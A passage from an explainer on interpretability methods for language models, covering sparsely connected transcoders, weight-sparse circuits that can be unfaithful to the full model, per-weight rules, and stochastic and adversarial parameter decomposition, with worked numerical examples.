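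If three earlier features have activations of 1, 4 and 1 and virtual weights of 2, 0.5 and −1, they contribute a total of 3 to a later feature. Masking the second connection reduces the total to 1. A missing arrow therefore means the replacement model has no such connection, whereas in a pruned attribution graph it may only mean the connection was weak. Interference weights between features that are never active together should also disappear, because training does nothing to preserve them.

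Drori looked most closely at a version in which the typical feature had about 100 incoming connections. Many features and connections made sense, but the reconstruction was poor and a large share of the features were never active. Some of this trouble came from ordinary transcoder training, since standard transcoders also had many inactive features. The masks also take a lot of memory, because connecting 10,000 features in one layer to 10,000 in another requires 100 million of them.

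Feature splitting makes connections harder to keep sparse, since a later feature that responds to animals may need a separate arrow from each species' feature. The attention patterns come from the original model and remain unexplained, as in the original attribution graphs.

### Small circuits that don't match the model

Drori later repeated the main experiments on sparse training, using models trained on simple stories. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (2026) confirms that sparse models usually have smaller circuits. This held clearly for two tasks about choosing pronouns, but in a third, about predicting question marks, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one, and these were only modestly smaller. The circuits looked readable, but many did not describe what the full model did.

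In one test, Drori used the pruning method to look for a circuit that a model should not have. The circuit had to complete sentences like "when Rita ran," with "when" if the name was female and "is" if it was male. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did so more than 95% of the time. The real task, choosing "she" or "he", took about 10 nodes, so the nonsense circuit was larger but still small enough to be mistaken for a real finding.

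Other circuits solved a real task, but not in the way the full model does. In the full model, one attention head attends from the end of the sentence to the name. The pruned circuit had no queries or keys for this head, so the head spread its attention evenly, and the circuit worked only because the remaining nodes responded only to names. In another case, a node distinguished questions from statements in the pruned circuit but not in the full model.

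The clearest failure involved sentences with two names, such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", which the model should continue with "him". Drori pruned using only sentences in which the two people had different genders. On those sentences, a circuit can succeed by matching the first person's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second person's. The full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81% even when both people had the same gender, so it can't have relied on the second rule. Of 100 pruning runs with different random starts, 77 reached the target loss, but many of those produced circuits that were almost always wrong when the genders matched.

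Pruning can also produce misleadingly small circuits because the model rescales the residual stream. Suppose a few nodes contribute 1 unit towards the right answer in a stream of length 10. After rescaling to length 1, their contribution is 0.1. If pruning removes other nodes and the stream shrinks to length 2, the same contribution becomes 0.5 after rescaling, so a few nodes appear to produce an effect that originally took many. Holding the scale at its original value led to much larger circuits, which generalised better in one model but worse in another.

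Drori set removed nodes to zero, which usually gave smaller circuits than replacing them with averages, as Gao and colleagues did. Averages might have produced more faithful circuits, though with around 100 more nodes for the simple pronoun task. The results therefore don't overturn the account of the bracket circuit, which correctly predicted errors in the full model. But they show that a small circuit with a low loss can be an artifact of the search. Comparing circuit sizes means little unless the circuits also behave like the full model on inputs the search did not use.

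### Explaining one weight at a time

Drori's criticism applies to pruning, and sparse models may be readable without it. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) removed one weight at a time and left the rest of the model intact. They used a language model to write a short rule for when each weight matters, such as "after a verb of speaking", based on where the predictions changed most.

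The researchers tested each rule on new text by restoring the weight only where the rule applied, then only where it didn't. Suppose the loss is 2.000 normally and 2.010 without the weight. If restoring the weight where the rule applies brings the loss down to 2.001, the rule accounts for 90% of the weight's effect. If restoring it everywhere else brings the loss down only to 2.009, the rule misses 10%. A rule had to account for at least 75% of the effect, miss no more than 25% and apply to at most half of the tokens.

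By this test, 15% of the nonzero weights sampled from one of Gao and colleagues' sparse models had a reliable rule, as did 9.6% of those from one of Drori's. The figures for two dense models were 1.5% and 0.4%. About a quarter of the weights with the largest effects in the sparse models passed. Sparse training helps, but most of the nonzero weights still lack a simple description. A rule for when a weight matters also doesn't explain what the weight contributes.

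### Dividing a weight matrix into parts

The second route starts from an ordinary network and leaves its weights as they are. Parameter decomposition looks for a set of parts that add up to those weights, with only a few parts needed for any one input. An example with two inputs and two outputs shows how such a part can differ from a single weight:

| | From input 1 | From input 2 |
|---|---|---|
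| To output 1 | 2 | 0 |
| To output 2 | 2 | 1 |

These weights are the sum of two parts. Part A sends twice the value of input 1 to output 1 and the value itself to output 2. Part B sends the sum of the two inputs to output 2. Each part therefore contributes 1 to the weight of 2 from input 1 to output 2, and neither part corresponds to a single weight. For the inputs 1 and −1, part B sends 0, so the network needs only part A. For the inputs 0 and 1, it needs only part B.

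Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues introduced the first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition, in early 2025. It imposes three conditions: the parts must add up to the original weights, each input must use as few parts as possible, and each part must be simple. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) explains that the method runs the network and uses gradients to estimate how much each part matters. It then adds up a fixed number of the most important parts, reruns the network with only those, and adjusts the parts so the output matches the original network's.

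In this version, each part was a complete set of weights, so 100 parts took 100 times as much memory as the network. The stochastic version uses much smaller parts. Each belongs to a single matrix and, like parts A and B, reads along one direction and writes along another. The method also trains a second network to predict how important each part is for each input, from 0 (not needed) to 1 (essential).

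To check these predictions, it switches the unneeded parts off by random amounts, which is a stricter test than switching them all off together. Suppose one part adds 3 to a score and another subtracts 3. Removing both leaves the score unchanged, so both would seem unimportant, but removing only one changes the score by 3. The random test therefore shows that both matter. In a comment on Drori's post, a researcher who works on parameter decomposition suggested testing pruned circuits in the same way, because a search can otherwise remove nodes whose effects cancel out.

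### Choosing the worst combination

The latest version, adversarial parameter decomposition or VPD, comes from Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. It keeps the random test and adds an adversary, which searches for the combination of supposedly unneeded parts that does the most damage:

weights in the test = m₁ × part 1 + m₂ × part 2 + …

Each multiplier m can be anywhere between that part's importance and 1, so an essential part, with an importance of 1, stays fully on, and a part with an importance of 0.4 can't fall below 0.4. Training reduces the errors that the random and adversarial tests cause, the importance values, and any difference between the original weights and the sum of the parts.

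A final penalty discourages parts that combine several jobs. It grows slightly faster than the number of tokens on which a part is important. For a part that is fully important on 200 tokens, it is proportional to 200 × log₂(201), or about 1,530. For two parts that are each fully important on 100 of those tokens, the total is only about 1,332, so training favours splitting the part if its jobs can be separated.

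Earlier versions of the approach found the right parts in toy networks with known mechanisms, even when a mechanism was spread over several neurons or layers, or used features in superposition. Researchers also used it to identify induction heads in a small transformer and applied it to one layer of GPT-2 small. Bushnaq and colleagues were the first to decompose a full language model with it, though they left out the matrices that convert tokens into activations and back. Their model has four layers and 67 million parameters.

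The decomposition was allowed 38,912 parts but used only about 10,000, and a typical token needed 205. In similar runs that allowed between half and four times as many parts, the number in use hardly changed, while transcoders kept adding features as their dictionaries grew. The difference comes from the tests, which switch unneeded parts back on. If training produced many specialised copies of one mechanism, the unneeded copies would add their outputs to the result and spoil it.

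The decomposition still loses a lot of the model's ability. With all the parts on, the loss was 2.72, almost the same as the original 2.71. With only the parts marked as important, it rose to between 2.94 and 3.02, a level the original model had reached after 8 to 12% of its training. Replacing a single layer of GPT-4 with its best autoencoder did about as much damage, although the two models are too different for a close comparison. VPD gave a better balance between accuracy and the number of active parts than standard transcoders did, but it no longer had a clear lead when the researchers trained all the methods towards the same goal.

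One advantage is that the parts can span several attention heads. In the second layer, one part of the query weights and one part of the key weights work together across several heads to make tokens attend to recent tokens. Removing the query part sharply reduced this attention. A diagram with heads as its nodes would need several boxes for this one mechanism.

### Six parts or 150

Bushnaq and colleagues drew circuits from these parts for prompts such as "The princess lost her crown". After "lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 59%. When they searched without random or adversarial tests for the fewest parts that could predict "her", they found a circuit of six.

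In the diagram, four parts detect "princess" and use attention in the last layer to carry the information that she is female to the word "lost". Two others detect the verb and make a pronoun more likely. With only these six parts on, the probability of "her" rises to 90%, but it falls below 0.05% when an adversary can switch the other parts partly back on.

A second search for a circuit that could withstand such an adversary kept 150 parts, and the probability of "her" then fell only to 44%. The six-part circuit shows two real routes to the answer, and removing one of its parts from the full model changed the prediction to "his". But the circuit leaves out whatever suppresses competing predictions. It also did better than the full model, which is a warning sign because the diagram is supposed to explain how that model works.

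The 150-part circuit isn't definitive either, because the researchers traced only its strongest routes and its size depends on how powerful the adversary is. The decomposition as a whole withstood a short adversarial search fairly well but failed badly against one eight times as long. Bushnaq and colleagues don't want it to withstand every adversary, because a strong enough one could exploit interference that the model never encounters in practice, but they don't yet know how strong an adversary it should withstand.

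The researchers also tested whether they understood a part of the model well enough to edit it. They chose a part that is active at the start of emoticons such as ":)" and changed its output so that the model would produce the surprised face ":o". The edit worked, but standard finetuning with 947 examples worked better and had fewer side effects. With only ten examples, finetuning caused more side effects in unrelated text than the edit did. The researchers had picked a task that suited their method, so this is only a first sign that such edits could be useful when examples are scarce.

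### What the arrows mean

The three approaches produce similar-looking diagrams with quite different contents:

| Approach | Node | Edge |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse training | A neuron or a single channel | A nonzero weight in a specially trained model |
| Sparsely connected transcoders | A learned feature | A virtual weight that training left switched on |
| Parameter decomposition | A part of a weight matrix | An estimate of one part's influence on another for one prompt |

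In the first two, an edge is part of the computation, so someone with the complete diagram could calculate the next activation, except that the transcoders take their attention patterns from the original model. In the third, the nodes come from the original model's own weights, but the edges only summarise how strongly one part affected another. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that nobody could calculate the model's output from such a graph alone. They estimate its edges from gradients, so the graph can contain the same kind of errors as edge attribution patching.

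Neither route has yet produced a diagram of a model in everyday use. VPD's developers called the approach "more-or-less ready" to apply at scale to models people care about in *Linkpost: Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), but the model they had decomposed was less than one four-thousandth the size of DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Gao and colleagues don't expect to explain a leading model completely with sparse training, because it would take too much computation. They suggest building a bridged sparse model for one narrow kind of behaviour, such as deception or refusing requests, which would take far less.
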